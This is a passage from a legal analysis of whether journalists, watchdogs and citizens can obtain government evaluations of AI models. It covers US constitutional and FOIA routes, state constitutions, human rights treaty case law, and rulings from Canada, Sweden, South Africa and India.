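The journalist's case is weak on experience, because the American government has published its own tests of AI models only since late 2024, and only a small share of them. The journalist could argue from older kinds of product testing, as courts sometimes do when an institution is new. But in the best comparisons, access depends on whether the product has been released. The Food and Drug Administration, for instance, generally keeps a new drug application confidential while it is pending and publishes its reviewers' reports once it approves the drug. This practice supports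 access to tests of models already on sale more than to tests of unreleased ones. The Ninth Circuit has remarked that logic alone may sometimes be enough, which is another reason to sue there.

On logic, much depends on how the judge characterizes the process. If it is measurement, secrecy often helps, because published questions end up in training data and developers might stop sharing versions of their models with the safeguards removed. Grand juries similarly work in secret so that witnesses speak more freely. If the process is deciding what to do about a dangerous model, openness is more useful, because outside scientists could catch a bad test and officials would find it harder to favour one company. The government would ask for Becker's version of the test and submit a declaration like the FBI's, saying that scores on a classified benchmark reveal which attacks the government can detect.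 A judge could reasonably rule either way.

The forum is the hardest problem, because an evaluation has no charge, opposing parties or neutral decision-maker, and officials may do nothing with the results. Under *McCaleb* that is at most advice, and under *Center for National Security Studies* it is information the executive has compiled for its own use. Only *Leigh* offers a way to avoid this problem, because it treated something that agency staff do in the field as a process the public might have a right to watch. But the plaintiff in *Leigh* wanted to watch an event in person, while the journalist wants a document about one.

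A journalist who met all these requirements would still have only a qualified right. The government would have to justify each redaction, which might lead to the release of the main findings but probably not the transcripts. If the evaluation were classified, even the release of the main findings would be doubtful. In *Dhiab v. Trump* (2017), the District of Columbia Circuit refused to unseal classified videos of force-feeding at Guantánamo Bay, although they were already court exhibits.

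The journalist would have a much stronger claim if Congress required a licence to release a frontier model and developers could contest a refusal before an independent official, with notice, evidence and cross-examination. That hearing would have most of the features that persuaded Keith. The evaluation report would be evidence in the case, so the journalist could ask for it as part of the record. The voluntary scheme has no such hearing, and Lutnick imposed the June controls by letter.

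If Anthropic had challenged the controls in court and the government had filed its technical evidence, the public would have had a much stronger claim to those papers than to the same papers in Commerce Department files. Courts strongly protect public access to their own records. MediaLawLetter's *Tennessee Supreme Court Orders Unsealing of Judicial Disqualification Records* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the court adopted a standard under which only a compelling interest justifies secrecy.

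### Other federal routes

The First Amendment also protects listeners, but only when a speaker wants to talk, so it does not give them a right to be told things. In *Houchins* the U.S. Supreme Court set aside the right to receive information as a separate matter. A listener's claim about AI testing would need a speaker whom the government has silenced, such as a developer that wants to publish its results but has accepted the nondisclosure terms of the voluntary framework.

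*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) makes it hard for listeners to challenge government restrictions on speakers in court. Two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pressed the platforms to remove posts. Some sued partly as listeners, arguing that they had been deprived of what others would have posted. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for a six-justice majority, held that they lacked standing, meaning a personal injury that a court could remedy. She called the listener theory "startlingly broad" because it would let any user sue over anyone else's censorship. A listener needs a concrete, specific connection to the speaker. A scientist working with a developer on the model at issue might have one, but a newspaper reader would not. A successful suit would lift the restriction on the speaker but would not open the government's own records.

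Due process can provide better access, but to fewer people. The Fifth Amendment requires fair procedure before the government takes someone's liberty or property, and the government may have to show that person its evidence. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the president had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farm projects near a Navy site. The D.C. Circuit held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. Anthropic, which said it had received only verbal evidence, might have made a similar argument in June 2026 if it could show that the controls took away a protected property interest.

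Anthropic's customers could not easily have joined in. The Supreme Court held in *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980) that residents of a nursing home had no right to a hearing before officials cut off the home's public funding, because the harm reached them only indirectly. People who lost access to Fable because Anthropic switched it off are in much the same position. A party that wins evidence this way gets it for its own defence and has no duty to publish it.

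The last federal route is the common-law right to inspect public records, which is older than the First Amendment and was narrow at first. The U.S. Supreme Court recounts in *McBurney* that English judges in 1837 turned away applicants who wanted to examine county spending, because "rational curiosity" was not the direct and tangible interest required. American courts later relaxed that requirement, and in *Nixon v. Warner Communications* (1978) the Court described a general but not absolute right to inspect and copy public records, including court records.

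The District of Columbia Circuit has largely ruled out using the common-law right of access to obtain federal agency records. In a 1996 case about the US Sentencing Commission, it defined a public record as a document that officials create and keep to record a decision or another matter of legal significance. A final report that led to a ban might qualify, while drafts and emails would not. But in *Center for National Security Studies* the same court held that FOIA displaces the common-law right wherever the Act applies.

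The common-law right might therefore survive only for bodies outside the Act, such as some of the White House offices now involved in AI testing. But the Presidential Records Act generally keeps White House papers from the public until five years after a president leaves office, and a court would probably hold that it displaces the common law too.

### What state constitutions add

Several state constitutions grant a general right of access to government records, which the federal Constitution does not. These provisions bind only state and local bodies, so they cannot be used to obtain records from the Commerce Department or the NSA.

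Montana's 1972 constitution has separate rights to participate in government and to know what it is doing. Article II, section 8 gives the public the right to a reasonable opportunity to participate in an agency's work before a final decision, as provided by law. Section 9 gives everyone the right to examine the documents of public bodies and observe their deliberations, unless the demand for individual privacy clearly outweighs the merits of disclosure.

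The Montana Supreme Court has linked the right to know to the right to participate. In *Bryan v. Yellowstone County Elementary School District No. 2* (2002), a parent who opposed closing a school was free to speak at the board meeting but had not received the district's internal comparison of schools before the board voted. The court held that the district had violated her right to know and therefore her right to participate, since she could not answer an analysis she had not seen. Few courts have accepted so directly that meaningful participation requires the information behind a decision.

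Section 9 is also unusual in naming only one exception, for individual privacy. The same court decided in 2003, in a case about a utility's filings, that this exception does not cover companies. Companies can still protect trade secrets under other law, including the federal constitution's protection of property. A Montana statute also lets officials withhold information whose release would endanger the public. If a Montana agency tested a chatbot before letting it handle benefit claims, the final report and most of the scores would very likely be open to the public.

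Article I, section 3(b) of the California constitution, which voters added in 2004, binds the legislature as well as officials. It declares that the writings of public officials and agencies shall be open to public scrutiny. Judges must interpret a law broadly if it furthers access and narrowly if it limits access. Any later statute or rule that limits access must come with findings that show what interest it protects and why that protection is needed. The provision preserves exceptions that already existed in 2004.

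The legislature can easily meet the findings requirement with a paragraph at the end of a bill. California's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, exempts from public disclosure the incident reports that developers file with the state, and lawmakers included such findings. The provision has more effect on agencies, which cannot create new secrecy on their own without giving reasons. It also has more effect in close cases, where it makes a judge more likely to order release.

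A claimant's access also depends on which records states hold. Besides the reports that developers file, state agencies have contracts for the AI tools they buy, results of any trials they ran before buying, complaints about the tools, and files from investigations by state attorneys general. Those records mostly concern whether a product works and treats people fairly. Few would show whether a model can help someone build a weapon or break into a network.

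State universities are a more likely source of tests like the federal ones. The University of California is a state body, so if a federal agency paid one of its laboratories to test a model, the state might hold copies of the questions, transcripts and scores. To withhold them, the university would cite the confidentiality terms of its federal contract and exemptions for unfinished research. The California constitution would require a judge to read those exemptions narrowly, but federal law would override it if the federal government had classified the material.

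## Rights to information in human rights treaties and other constitutions

American judges have mostly refused to find a right to government records in the First Amendment. Elsewhere, human rights courts and several supreme courts have found one in similar guarantees of free expression, and some constitutions grant it explicitly. Few of these rights bind the US government, so they matter more for access to tests by UK AISI and by institutes in other countries whose courts enforce them.

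### The United Nations covenant

More than 170 states, including the United States and Britain, have ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966. Article 19(2) gives everyone the freedom to "seek, receive and impart" information.

In 2011 the UN Human Rights Committee, a panel of 18 experts that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, interpreted Article 19 of the treaty as including a right of access to information held by public bodies. Its General Comment 34 covers any record such a body holds, whatever its form, source or date. That would include a log file from an AI test, and a developer's instructions for running its model once officials had a copy. The committee added that governments should publish information of public interest without waiting for a request.

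According to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Article 19*, the Committee had recognised the right shortly before, in the case of a Kyrgyz citizen who wanted statistics on executions. His government treated those figures as secret, so his case is a fair parallel to a request for AI test scores. States may still restrict access by law where necessary, for instance to protect national security or other people's rights. But the Committee wrote that they may not use secrecy laws to withhold information of legitimate public interest that does not harm national security.

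Article 25 of the covenant separately gives citizens the right to take part in public affairs, directly or through representatives they have chosen. In *General Comment 25 (57)* (1996), the UN Human Rights Committee explained that citizens also take part through public debate, which needs a free flow of information between citizens, candidates and elected representatives. It did not mention a right to official files. When the committee connected Article 25 to Article 19 in 2011, it wrote only that the media should have access to information on public affairs. This supports the general link between self-government and information, but it doesn't address the harder task of showing that a citizen needs a particular document.

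American courts will not enforce the covenant's right to information directly. When the Senate consented to ratification in 1992, it declared that the covenant's main articles were "not self-executing", meaning that judges cannot apply them until Congress turns them into ordinary law. The Supreme Court relied on that declaration in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004). A lawyer could still cite Article 19 to argue for a broad reading of FOIA, because courts prefer to interpret unclear statutes in line with treaties, but judges rarely decide records cases that way. Individuals in the United States and Britain cannot bring complaints to the Committee, because neither country has accepted the protocol that allows them. Campaigners in both countries can only ask the Committee to raise unpublished AI evaluations when it next reviews the government's record.

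### The Chilean logging case

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights was the first international court to hold that people have a right to information held by the state, in *Claude Reyes v. Chile* (2006). In May 1998 Marcel Claude Reyes, an economist who ran an environmental foundation, wrote to Chile's Foreign Investment Committee about Río Cóndor, a logging project in the far south in which foreign investors had approval to invest $180 million. He asked for seven items and received four, which did not include the material that had persuaded officials that the investors were sound.

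He never received a written refusal. Eight years later, the official responsible told the court that publishing a company's financial data would have helped its competitors, discouraged investment and so harmed the country's development. An AI institute that depends on developers' goodwill could give a very similar reason today for withholding its safety evaluations.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled against Chile, holding that Article 13 of the American Convention on Human Rights, which includes the freedom to "seek" information, lets anyone request information from the state without showing a personal interest in it. The state must supply the information or explain why the convention allows it to refuse. The court applied a principle of maximum disclosure, under which all official information is presumed open and the state has to prove that an exception applies. A restriction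 must have a basis in law, serve a purpose that the convention permits, and limit access as little as possible.

The ruling offers limited help against trade secret claims. Chile lost because it had no law authorising the refusal and had given no reasons at the time, so the court never had to decide whether a company's finances could stay secret. It ordered Chile to release the missing information or issue a reasoned refusal. A government with a proper exemption for confidential business information would have a much stronger case.

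The applicants' lawyer also claimed a breach of Article 23, the right to take part in government. The court declined to examine that claim separately because it had already considered the same arguments under Article 13. There it reasoned that people need information of public interest to exercise democratic control over officials. It thus treated participation as a reason for the right to information, and a claimant in an AI case would do well to plead it the same way. The court could not hear such a case against the United States, which signed the American Convention in 1977 but never ratified it.

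### Europe's four conditions

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to "receive and impart information". An early draft also protected the freedom to "seek" it, but the drafters dropped the word in 1950 without recording why. For decades the European Court of Human Rights held that governments may not stop people from receiving information that others are willing to share, but need not provide information themselves. Justice Stewart took a similar view in the Santa Rita jail case.

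The court began to shift in 2006, when it accepted in a case about the Temelín nuclear power station that refusing documents to a Czech environmental group interfered with the group's freedom to receive information. It still found the refusal justified. In *Access to State-Held Information as a Fundamental Right under the European Convention*, Hins and Voorhoof (2007) wondered whether the decision was the start of a new era.

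The Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, suspected that police kept appointing the same lawyers as public defenders. It asked police departments for the lawyers' names and the number of appointments each had received. Seventeen departments answered promptly, but two refused throughout, arguing that the names were personal data. In *Magyar Helsinki Bizottság v. Hungary* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for the group by fifteen votes to two.

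In *Magyar Helsinki Bizottság v Hungary*, the judges repeated that Article 10 gives no general right to official information. But they held that a right can arise when a court has already ordered disclosure, or when someone needs the information to exercise freedom of expression. Schaap-Rubio Imbers (2016) called this a "(limited) right of access". Whether a refusal interferes with that right depends on the purpose of the request, the nature of the information, the role of the applicant, and whether the information is "ready and available".

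Britain belongs to the convention, and its government intervened in the case to argue that Article 10 did not apply. British courts have resisted the new reading of the article, so a British claimant might have to go to the European Court of Human Rights to benefit from it. For example, a British watchdog group might ask UK AISI for an unpublished report on an American model after a minister has cited it in deciding not to restrict the model.

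The group's purpose must be to inform the public, and the group must explain why it needs this report to do so. *Evolution of the Court's jurisprudence on access to information under Article 10* (Benkó, 2026), a presentation to a Council of Europe committee, describes a German journalist who wanted the files on a former state premier who died in a Swiss hotel in 1987. He lost because he had relied on his role as a journalist and the public interest in the affair, without showing why he needed to see the files himself. Another applicant did not explain the purpose until the case reached the Strasbourg court, which was too late. A group that writes "the public deserves to know about AI" would probably fail. It should say that it is investigating why the minister left the model on sale, and that only this report shows what the minister knew. The UK Freedom of Information Act does not require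 requesters to give reasons, but this group should give them anyway.

The information must also matter to the public. Under the Hungarian judgment, this partly means that disclosure should allow "participation in public governance by the public at large". A report behind a ministerial decision easily qualifies. Calling it an internal document would not change that. In *Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog Polska v. Poland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation after Polish authorities refused to release the meeting calendars of the country's top constitutional judges on the ground that they were internal. Moving the report to an outside contractor might not help either. Benkó cites a Hungarian case about foundations set up by the central bank, in which the court treated information they held as a matter of public interest because they performed public functions.

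When it considers the applicant's role, the court gives most weight to requests from "watchdogs", a term that covers journalists, campaign groups, academics and even popular bloggers. It also looks at their record. A Ukrainian group that worked on media law lost its claim to legal opinions that the country's constitutional court had used, partly because it had no evident experience of constitutional questions. A group that has published on AI should qualify, but a developer that wants to know how a competitor's model performed would struggle. The American FOIA treats the two requests alike. The European test therefore screens out many of the commercial requesters who, as Pozen found, dominate requests at some American agencies.

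A finished report is ready and available, since officials only have to find it. A watchdog that is refused access should therefore be able to show that the refusal interferes with its freedom of expression.

### From the report to the transcripts

If the group then asks for the raw transcripts, its role is unchanged, but it will find the purpose harder to establish. In a Georgian case, journalists who were refused a criminal file lost because they had managed to continue their investigation without it. Similarly, someone who already has UK AISI's report and scores can usually write the article without the transcripts.

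The watchdog's best reply comes from the Hungarian case, where the court rejected the government's suggestion that anonymous statistics would have been enough, because the Helsinki Committee could not have produced verifiable results without the names. Readers have a similar problem with scores published without logs. Nobody can tell from the published Kimi K3 scores, for example, whether the model failed because it lacked the ability or because the test had a fault. A group would have a decent argument that it needs the transcripts if its engineers could rescore the runs, but not if it merely wanted to look at them.

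The public interest is also less obvious. A transcript mostly records what a company's product did, though it shows whether a public body tested the product competently.

Access depends on which records the institute keeps. Inspect, the software that UK AISI developed for its tests, logs each run by default, so the records should exist at least initially. But in the Polish case, the same group lost the part of its claim seeking six months of entry records from the constitutional court's building, because no law required anyone to keep them and nobody could verify that the logbook existed. A watchdog should therefore cite published scores as evidence that the underlying logs exist.

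Officials might object that removing dangerous passages from thousands of pages is too much work. The court has been sceptical of this objection where a public body's own practices caused the difficulty, as when an Austrian land commission had not published its decisions. It is hard to predict whether the court would be as sceptical about logs full of attack code.

A watchdog that meets all four conditions has shown only that the refusal interferes with its rights. The state can still justify the refusal if it has a basis in law, serves one of the aims listed in Article 10, and is necessary in a democratic society. Those aims include national security and preventing the disclosure of information received in confidence, and the second would cover much of what developers supply.

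Hungary lost at this stage because its authorities had never weighed the public interest in the names. The Netherlands fared better when broadcasters asked for its government's crisis files on flight MH17, the airliner shot down over Ukraine in 2014. Dutch authorities released some documents, redacted others and withheld the rest, partly to protect officials' personal opinions in internal papers and relations with other states. The Strasbourg judges accepted that the authorities had balanced the interests carefully. On that approach, the state could easily justify withholding working attack code, and often internal drafts, but would find it much harder to defend a blanket refusal to release the report.

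The Council of Europe's Convention on Access to Official Documents, in force since December 2020, gives everyone a right to request official documents without stating reasons. Britain has not joined the convention.

### When the file is secret, or the published version is wrong

Article 10 can apply to requests for classified records. Vladimir Šeks, a retired Croatian politician, was writing a history of the country's founding and asked for 56 presidential records from the 1990s, all classified at the highest level of secrecy. The president's office declassified 31 and kept 25 secret, and Šeks sued. In *Case of Šeks v. Croatia* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights held that secret records can be "ready and available", even if declassifying them takes a lot of work. The court also considered it irrelevant whether the records were crucial to his book, which is not easy to reconcile with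 the Georgian decision. It therefore found that Article 10 applied.

Šeks still lost. The court gives governments wide latitude to decide what threatens national security and admits that it is poorly placed to second-guess them. But it requires that an independent body be able to examine the reasons for secrecy, in proceedings where the applicant can contest them. Croatia's information commissioner had read the documents and agreed with the president, and three other courts or agencies had considered the request. Three judges of Croatia's constitutional court had dissented, and two of them objected that the authorities expected Šeks to trust an assessment he could not question.

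For a classified AI evaluation, this means that a European watchdog has a good claim to have someone independent read the file but a poor claim to read it itself. Independent review is still worth having, and Šeks did get more than half of the records he requested, although the president's office released them before any outsider had reviewed the decision.

A secrecy label needs a legal basis. In *Case of Yuriy Chumak v. Ukraine* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation after officials refused to release presidential decrees marked "not for publication" and "not for printing", labels that did not exist in national legislation. An AI institute that refused a request only because it had promised a developer confidentiality could face the same problem, unless a statute made such promises a ground for refusal.

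A published summary can also leave people as badly informed as a refusal would. France plans to bury its most dangerous nuclear waste near the village of Bure. Campaigners worried that centuries from now, people who had forgotten the site might drill into it for geothermal heat. ANDRA, the public agency responsible, is required by law to inform the public. It drilled a test hole in 2008 and reported that the heat resource was "low-level".

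Six associations sued, saying that ANDRA had used a weak pump and chosen a convenient standard. One passage of the official safety guide ruled out sites with underground resources of "exceptional" value, and another ruled out sites of "particular" geothermal value. ANDRA had assessed only whether the heat was exceptional. In 2013 an outside firm concluded that the resource had economic potential.

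In *Association Burestop 55 and Others v. France* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights said that giving people dishonest, inaccurate or inadequate information when the law requires that they be informed is "akin to a denial of access". It also said that those affected must be able to challenge the information's content and quality in court. Five of the applicant associations had been able to do so, and the Court found no violation of Article 10 in their case, though it thought the French appeal court should have explained its decision better.

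AI evaluations invite the same kind of dispute, because whether a model is "dangerous" often depends on where the testers put the threshold. Ro Khanna's complaint that CAISI had stopped reporting on censorship in Chinese models also concerns inadequate information. Under *Burestop*, a European court could hear such a complaint if the agency had a statutory duty to inform the public. UK AISI publishes by choice, so a claim against it would be weaker. The French courts also relied heavily on three expert bodies' approval of ANDRA's work. A British judge with no background in machine learning might be similarly reassured if another institute agreed with UK AISI.

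### People exposed to a hazard

A separate line of European cases gives people a right to information about dangers they face. These cases rely on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to respect for private and family life. People do not have to be journalists or campaigners to claim this right to information.

The women who brought *Guerra v. Italy* (1998) lived about a kilometre from a chemical factory in Manfredonia, where an accident in 1976 had put some 150 people in hospital with arsenic poisoning. They complained that the authorities had not told local people about the risks or what to do in an emergency. The European Court of Human Rights rejected their claim under Article 10, because the freedom to receive information does not oblige a state to collect and publish it unprompted. But the judges unanimously found a violation of Article 8, according to a summary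 by ELAW, a network of environmental lawyers. The women had waited until the factory stopped making fertiliser in 1994 for information they needed to judge whether it was safe to stay.

*Roche v. United Kingdom* (2005) concerned a danger that the state itself had created. As a soldier in the early 1960s, Thomas Roche took part in mustard gas and nerve gas tests at the Porton Down laboratory. He later sought the records to find out whether the tests explained his illnesses, and the government released papers piecemeal over several years. The court again found no breach of Article 10, but it held that Article 8 required an effective and accessible procedure for obtaining all the relevant information, and thought that he should not have had to go to court to get it.

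Roche's case would help someone who took part in a government experiment on how chatbots affect their users and later had reason to worry about the effects. *Guerra* could apply more widely, because the danger came from an industrial plant rather than a government experiment, and the state failed to tell people what they needed to know. If UK AISI found that a popular chatbot gave dangerous advice to people with a particular illness, those people could argue that the government had to warn them.

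Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, people at risk from an AI model could expect only a warning, because the article entitles them to enough information to judge their own risk. They could do that without the evaluation transcripts, and usually without the full report. It is also doubtful whether Article 8 covers the dangers that AI institutes worry about most, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, because these threaten nearly everyone and the European Court of Human Rights looks for people who are particularly exposed. That group can be large. In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), on the illegal dumping and burning of waste near Naples, the affected area had almost three million inhabitants, and the court, relying on the right to life, told Italy to set up a public information platform. But the court could identify the affected area, and nobody can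 do that for the potential victims of a model that writes malicious code.

### Canada and Sweden

Canada's constitution does not mention access to information, but its Supreme Court has found a narrow right to it in section 2(b) of the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which protects freedom of expression. In 1997 an Ontario judge halted the murder prosecution of two men because of misconduct by police and prosecutors. The provincial police investigated and cleared everyone in a short press release, without giving reasons. The Criminal Lawyers' Association asked for the investigators' report of more than 300 pages and for two documents containing legal advice. Ontario's access law let the public interest override some exemptions, but not those for law enforcement records and legal advice. The association argued that this gap was unconstitutional.

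In *Ontario v. Criminal Lawyers' Association* (2010), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the Charter requires disclosure only where, without it, "meaningful public discussion" of a matter of public interest would be substantially impeded. Even then, the government can rely on a recognised privilege or show that release would interfere with the proper functioning of the institution. The association lost at the first step, because the trial judge had already described the misconduct at issue in a public ruling. The court also thought that officials had to consider the public interest when deciding whether to apply the exemptions they had relied on, and it sent the decision on releasing the police report back to be made again.

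The facts resemble the American decision on Fable in June 2026, because the police announced a conclusion and kept the grounds secret, as Lutnick did. If a Canadian minister banned a model that way, a claimant could argue that nobody outside government could discuss whether the ban was justified, and that no judge had set out the facts in public. But once the minister published the main findings, people could discuss the ban, and a demand for transcripts would probably fail. The government would also argue that developers will not lend their models to an institute that cannot keep secrets, which is the kind of harm to an institution's work that the court had in mind.

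Canada has had an AI Safety Institute since 2024 and takes part in joint tests with Britain, so Canadian files may contain other countries' results. Canada's federal access law generally forbids officials to release information that a foreign government supplied in confidence. A requester would have to rely on the Charter to overcome that rule, and few claimants have won under the Supreme Court's 2010 test.

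Sweden has the oldest rule and probably the simplest. Its 1766 Freedom of the Press Act opened official documents to the public, and today's version is one of the country's constitutional laws. Anyone may ask to see an official document, anonymously and without giving a reason, and the authority must answer promptly. The constitution lists the interests that can justify secrecy, including national security, foreign relations, official inspections and the economic circumstances of individuals and companies. Parliament must set out the details in a separate statute, and anyone refused access can appeal to a court.

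Swedish law would treat the documents in an evaluation file differently than American law would. Anything a developer submitted would become an official document on arrival, and the agency's report would become one when officials finished it or sent it out. Drafts and working notes generally do not count unless the agency archives them, so the agency needs no exemption to withhold most internal material.

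Test questions would be official documents, but Sweden's secrecy statute protects questions in official examinations where release would defeat the examination's purpose. Lawmakers had human candidates in mind, so a court would have to decide whether the provision covers tests of a language model. The usual grounds for secrecy would apply to the developer's material and any dangerous findings. A requester would still have a good chance of seeing the testing agreement and the less sensitive parts of the report, without having to argue that they are a watchdog.

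### Does the right to vote reach AI evaluations?

The South African and Indian courts have come closest to accepting that voters need particular information to vote properly. Section 32 of South Africa's constitution gives everyone access to any information held by the state, and to information held by anyone else that is "required for the exercise or protection of any rights". In *My Vote Counts v. Minister of Justice* (2018), a case brought by a campaign group, the Constitutional Court read section 32 together with the right to vote and to make political choices. It held that voters cannot make an informed choice without knowing who funds parties and independent candidates, and gave Parliament 18 months to amend the access to information law so that people could obtain this information.

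India's Supreme Court reached a similar result in February 2024, when five judges unanimously struck down the electoral bonds scheme. Since 2018, donors could buy bonds from the State Bank of India and give them to political parties anonymously. The court held that the guarantee of free speech in Article 19(1)(a) of the constitution includes a voter's right to information essential to voting, and that money can buy influence over policy. The government had argued that anonymity kept illegal cash out of politics and protected donors from retaliation. The judges found that less restrictive means were available and that privacy did not protect donations made in return for favours. They ordered the bank to hand over its records, refused its request for more than three extra months, and had the donors' names published in March.

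Both judgments concerned money given to the parties on the ballot, which is very different from an evaluation of a company's AI product. Neither court held that the right to vote gives access to official files on subjects such as bridges or vaccines. A voter's argument for access to an AI evaluation would cover those files too, since it would rest on the claims that voters judge the government's record in elections, that AI policy is part of that record, and that the evaluation shows whether the policy was sound.

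The reasoning does fit a few evaluations. If a government tested whether chatbots gave people false information about candidates or polling places, and withheld the results until after the election, the link to voting would be direct. The link would also be strong if a developer had given money to the governing party and its model had then passed a lenient test. Indian journalists used the bond records to match donations with public contracts and criminal investigations. Someone checking whether an AI company had received a favour would need the evaluation to compare with the company's donations.

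For most evaluations, however, citizens of South Africa and India do not need an argument based on the right to vote. Section 32 of the South African constitution covers everything the state holds, and requires a connection to another right only for records in private hands. *My Vote Counts* may therefore be more useful against a developer than against a government institute. In India, the Supreme Court accepted a general right to know about state affairs in 1975, long before its rulings on voters and donors. That case concerned the security rules for the prime minister's travel, and even there the court told the lower court to reconsider the government's claim to secrecy.

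That older right also tends to conflict with national security claims, and obtaining a document can take years. In 2002 President Thabo Mbeki sent two South African judges to assess Zimbabwe's presidential election. The Mail & Guardian, a newspaper, requested their report in 2008. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2011 that the state had to prove its grounds for secrecy and that a judge could read the report in private to check them. The newspaper received the report in 2014. It showed that the judges had not considered the election free and fair.

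An Indian case is closer to an AI evaluation. In 2021 India's Supreme Court appointed technical experts to test whether someone had infected citizens' phones with Pegasus, an Israeli spyware program sold to governments. They examined 29 phones and found malware in five, but could not establish that it was Pegasus. The court announced these findings but kept the report sealed. In 2025 its judges indicated that individuals could ask whether their own phones were affected, but that a report touching on national security should not be discussed publicly.

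## How a request under the US Freedom of Information Act works

FOIA is the main route for someone refused a federal evaluation file, because they cannot appeal to the European Court of Human Rights and the First Amendment will probably not help. Unlike the constitutional claims, FOIA has deadlines, a fee schedule and settled rules on who must prove what.

### Making a request

Any person, American or not, may request records without giving a reason. The one exception in the U.S. Code bars intelligence agencies from releasing records to foreign governments or their representatives. A British official could therefore request a CAISI report from NIST but not from the NSA, while a British newspaper could request it from either.

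The requester must "reasonably describe" the records, meaning well enough for an employee who knows the subject to find them without unreasonable effort. Agencies do not have to answer questions or write new documents, so "How dangerous is GPT-5.6?" is not a valid request. A request for "the final report of every evaluation CAISI completed before 5 May 2026, except those on its website" should be valid, since NIST has said that there were more than 40 evaluations. Requesters can also choose the format if the agency can readily supply it, so anyone who wants transcripts should ask for the original log files.

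Asking for too much is risky. In 2025 the Energy Department told the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, that one of its requests had turned up 92,823 pages. The group had three business days to clarify the request, or the department would treat it as "voluntarily withdrawn", according to the National Security Archive's *Clarify or Close* (2026). Transcripts from a single AI evaluation could easily run to more pages than that. Asking for the reports first and the transcripts later is safer, because an agency can combine related requests from the same person and treat them as one.

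Commercial requesters pay for searching, copying and the time officials spend checking for exempt passages. Journalists and academic researchers pay only for copying. An agency must reduce or waive the fees if release would probably contribute significantly to public understanding of the government's operations and does not mainly serve the requester's commercial interest. A request about a model's abilities could fail that test, because a company's product is not a government operation. A request about how CAISI tests models, or what officials knew before they banned one, is much more likely to pass.

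Requesters can also ask to go to the front of the queue by certifying a "compelling need". This means either a threat to someone's life or safety or, for people whose main work is informing the public, an urgent need to report on something the government has done. A reporter who asked for the evidence behind Lutnick's letter in June 2026 would have had a strong case, but a machine-learning professor might not, because informing the public is not a professor's main work.

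### Deadlines and delays

An agency has 20 working days to decide whether to comply. It can take ten more if it has to consult another agency or collect a great many records, and the Commerce Department would very likely consult the NSA about an AI evaluation. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit held that an agency meets the deadline only if it has gathered and reviewed the documents and said what it will release and which exemptions it will claim. The agency must then release the documents "promptly", but there is no fixed date.

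Few agencies with sensitive records meet this deadline. The Justice Department's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026) lists a record 1,707,197 requests in the year to September 2025. At the end of that year, 339,671 requests were overdue, 27 per cent more than a year earlier. Full-time staff working on requests fell from 5,628 to 4,823 over the same year. The NSA's figures are in the *DoW FY2025 Annual Report*, published by the Department of War, formerly the Defense Department.

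| Step | Legal limit | Average, whole government | Average, NSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to expedite | 10 calendar days | 25 days | 10 days |
| Answering a simple request | 20 working days, or 30 | 49 days | 94 days |
| Answering a complex request | 20 working days, or 30 | three-quarters within 100 days | 998 days |
| Deciding an appeal | 20 working days | 94 days | 27 days |

A request for an AI evaluation would almost certainly count as complex. Agencies report these response times in working days, so 998 days is about four years, and developers replace their leading models several times in that period. The NSA's oldest open request dates from May 2011. During the year, the agency agreed to expedite one request and refused to expedite 39. It closed 1,752 requests, of which it granted 29 in full and 333 in part, and denied 720 entirely under exemptions.

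NIST, which would handle a request for CAISI's files, is also falling behind. It closed 35 requests between April and June 2026 and had 275 overdue, according to the Commerce Department's *Fiscal Year 2026 Quarter 3* (2026). At that pace, it would need about two years to clear the backlog with no new requests. In one quarter in early 2025, it closed 75 and had 232 overdue, according to the department's *Fiscal Year 2025 Quarter 2* (2025). Commerce's export-control bureau, whose evaluation of "diversion risks" Lutnick cited when he lifted the controls on Anthropic, had 180 overdue requests in mid-2026.

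If an agency misses the deadline, the requester can sue immediately. The judge may give the agency more time in exceptional circumstances, but an ordinary heavy workload qualifies only if the agency is making reasonable progress on its backlog. Based on these figures, NIST would struggle to show such progress.

### Appeal and lawsuit

If an agency refuses a request within the legal deadline, the requester must normally appeal within the agency before suing, and has at least 90 days to do so. In the year to September 2025, the NSA decided 135 appeals and at least partly reversed its original decision in 22. Congress also set up a mediator within the National Archives, the Office of Government Information Services (OGIS). It handled 6,061 cases that year (OGIS, 2026), but it cannot order an agency to release anything.

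The requester can then sue in federal court in Washington, in the district where the records are kept, or in the district where the requester lives. The judge decides afresh ("de novo") whether the agency may withhold the record, and can read it in private. If the requester wins, or the agency gives in after the suit begins, the court can make the government pay the requester's legal fees. In national security cases, however, judges give officials' sworn statements much more weight than "de novo" suggests.

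Suing often gets a quicker answer, but the agency may still withhold the records. The Justice Department told the Freedom of the Press Foundation that it would need 620 days to process a request for one legal memo on whether President Trump could accept a jet from Qatar. The group sued, and in November 2026 the department withheld the whole memo, according to CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege*.

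If a requester sues, the agency usually has to produce a Vaughn index, which itemises what it is withholding and matches each part to an exemption. The index is named after Robert Vaughn, a law professor who asked for reports in which the Civil Service Commission evaluated how other agencies managed their staff. The government gave only general reasons for refusing, and in 1973 the D.C. Circuit required an itemised list because Vaughn could not argue about documents he had never seen. For an AI evaluation, the index might list a 40-page report, its date and the exemption claimed for each section. Even a requester who lost would learn how many reports there were and when officials finished them.

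### Is the body an agency?

FOIA applies only to records that belong to an agency, and its exemptions matter only once that condition is met. The definition of an agency excludes Congress and the courts, so nobody can use FOIA to get the copy of an evaluation that a Senate committee holds. It includes the executive departments and everything inside them, so it covers Commerce and the NSA, which is part of the Department of War. Commerce's AI testing centre is covered even though it only tests and advises.

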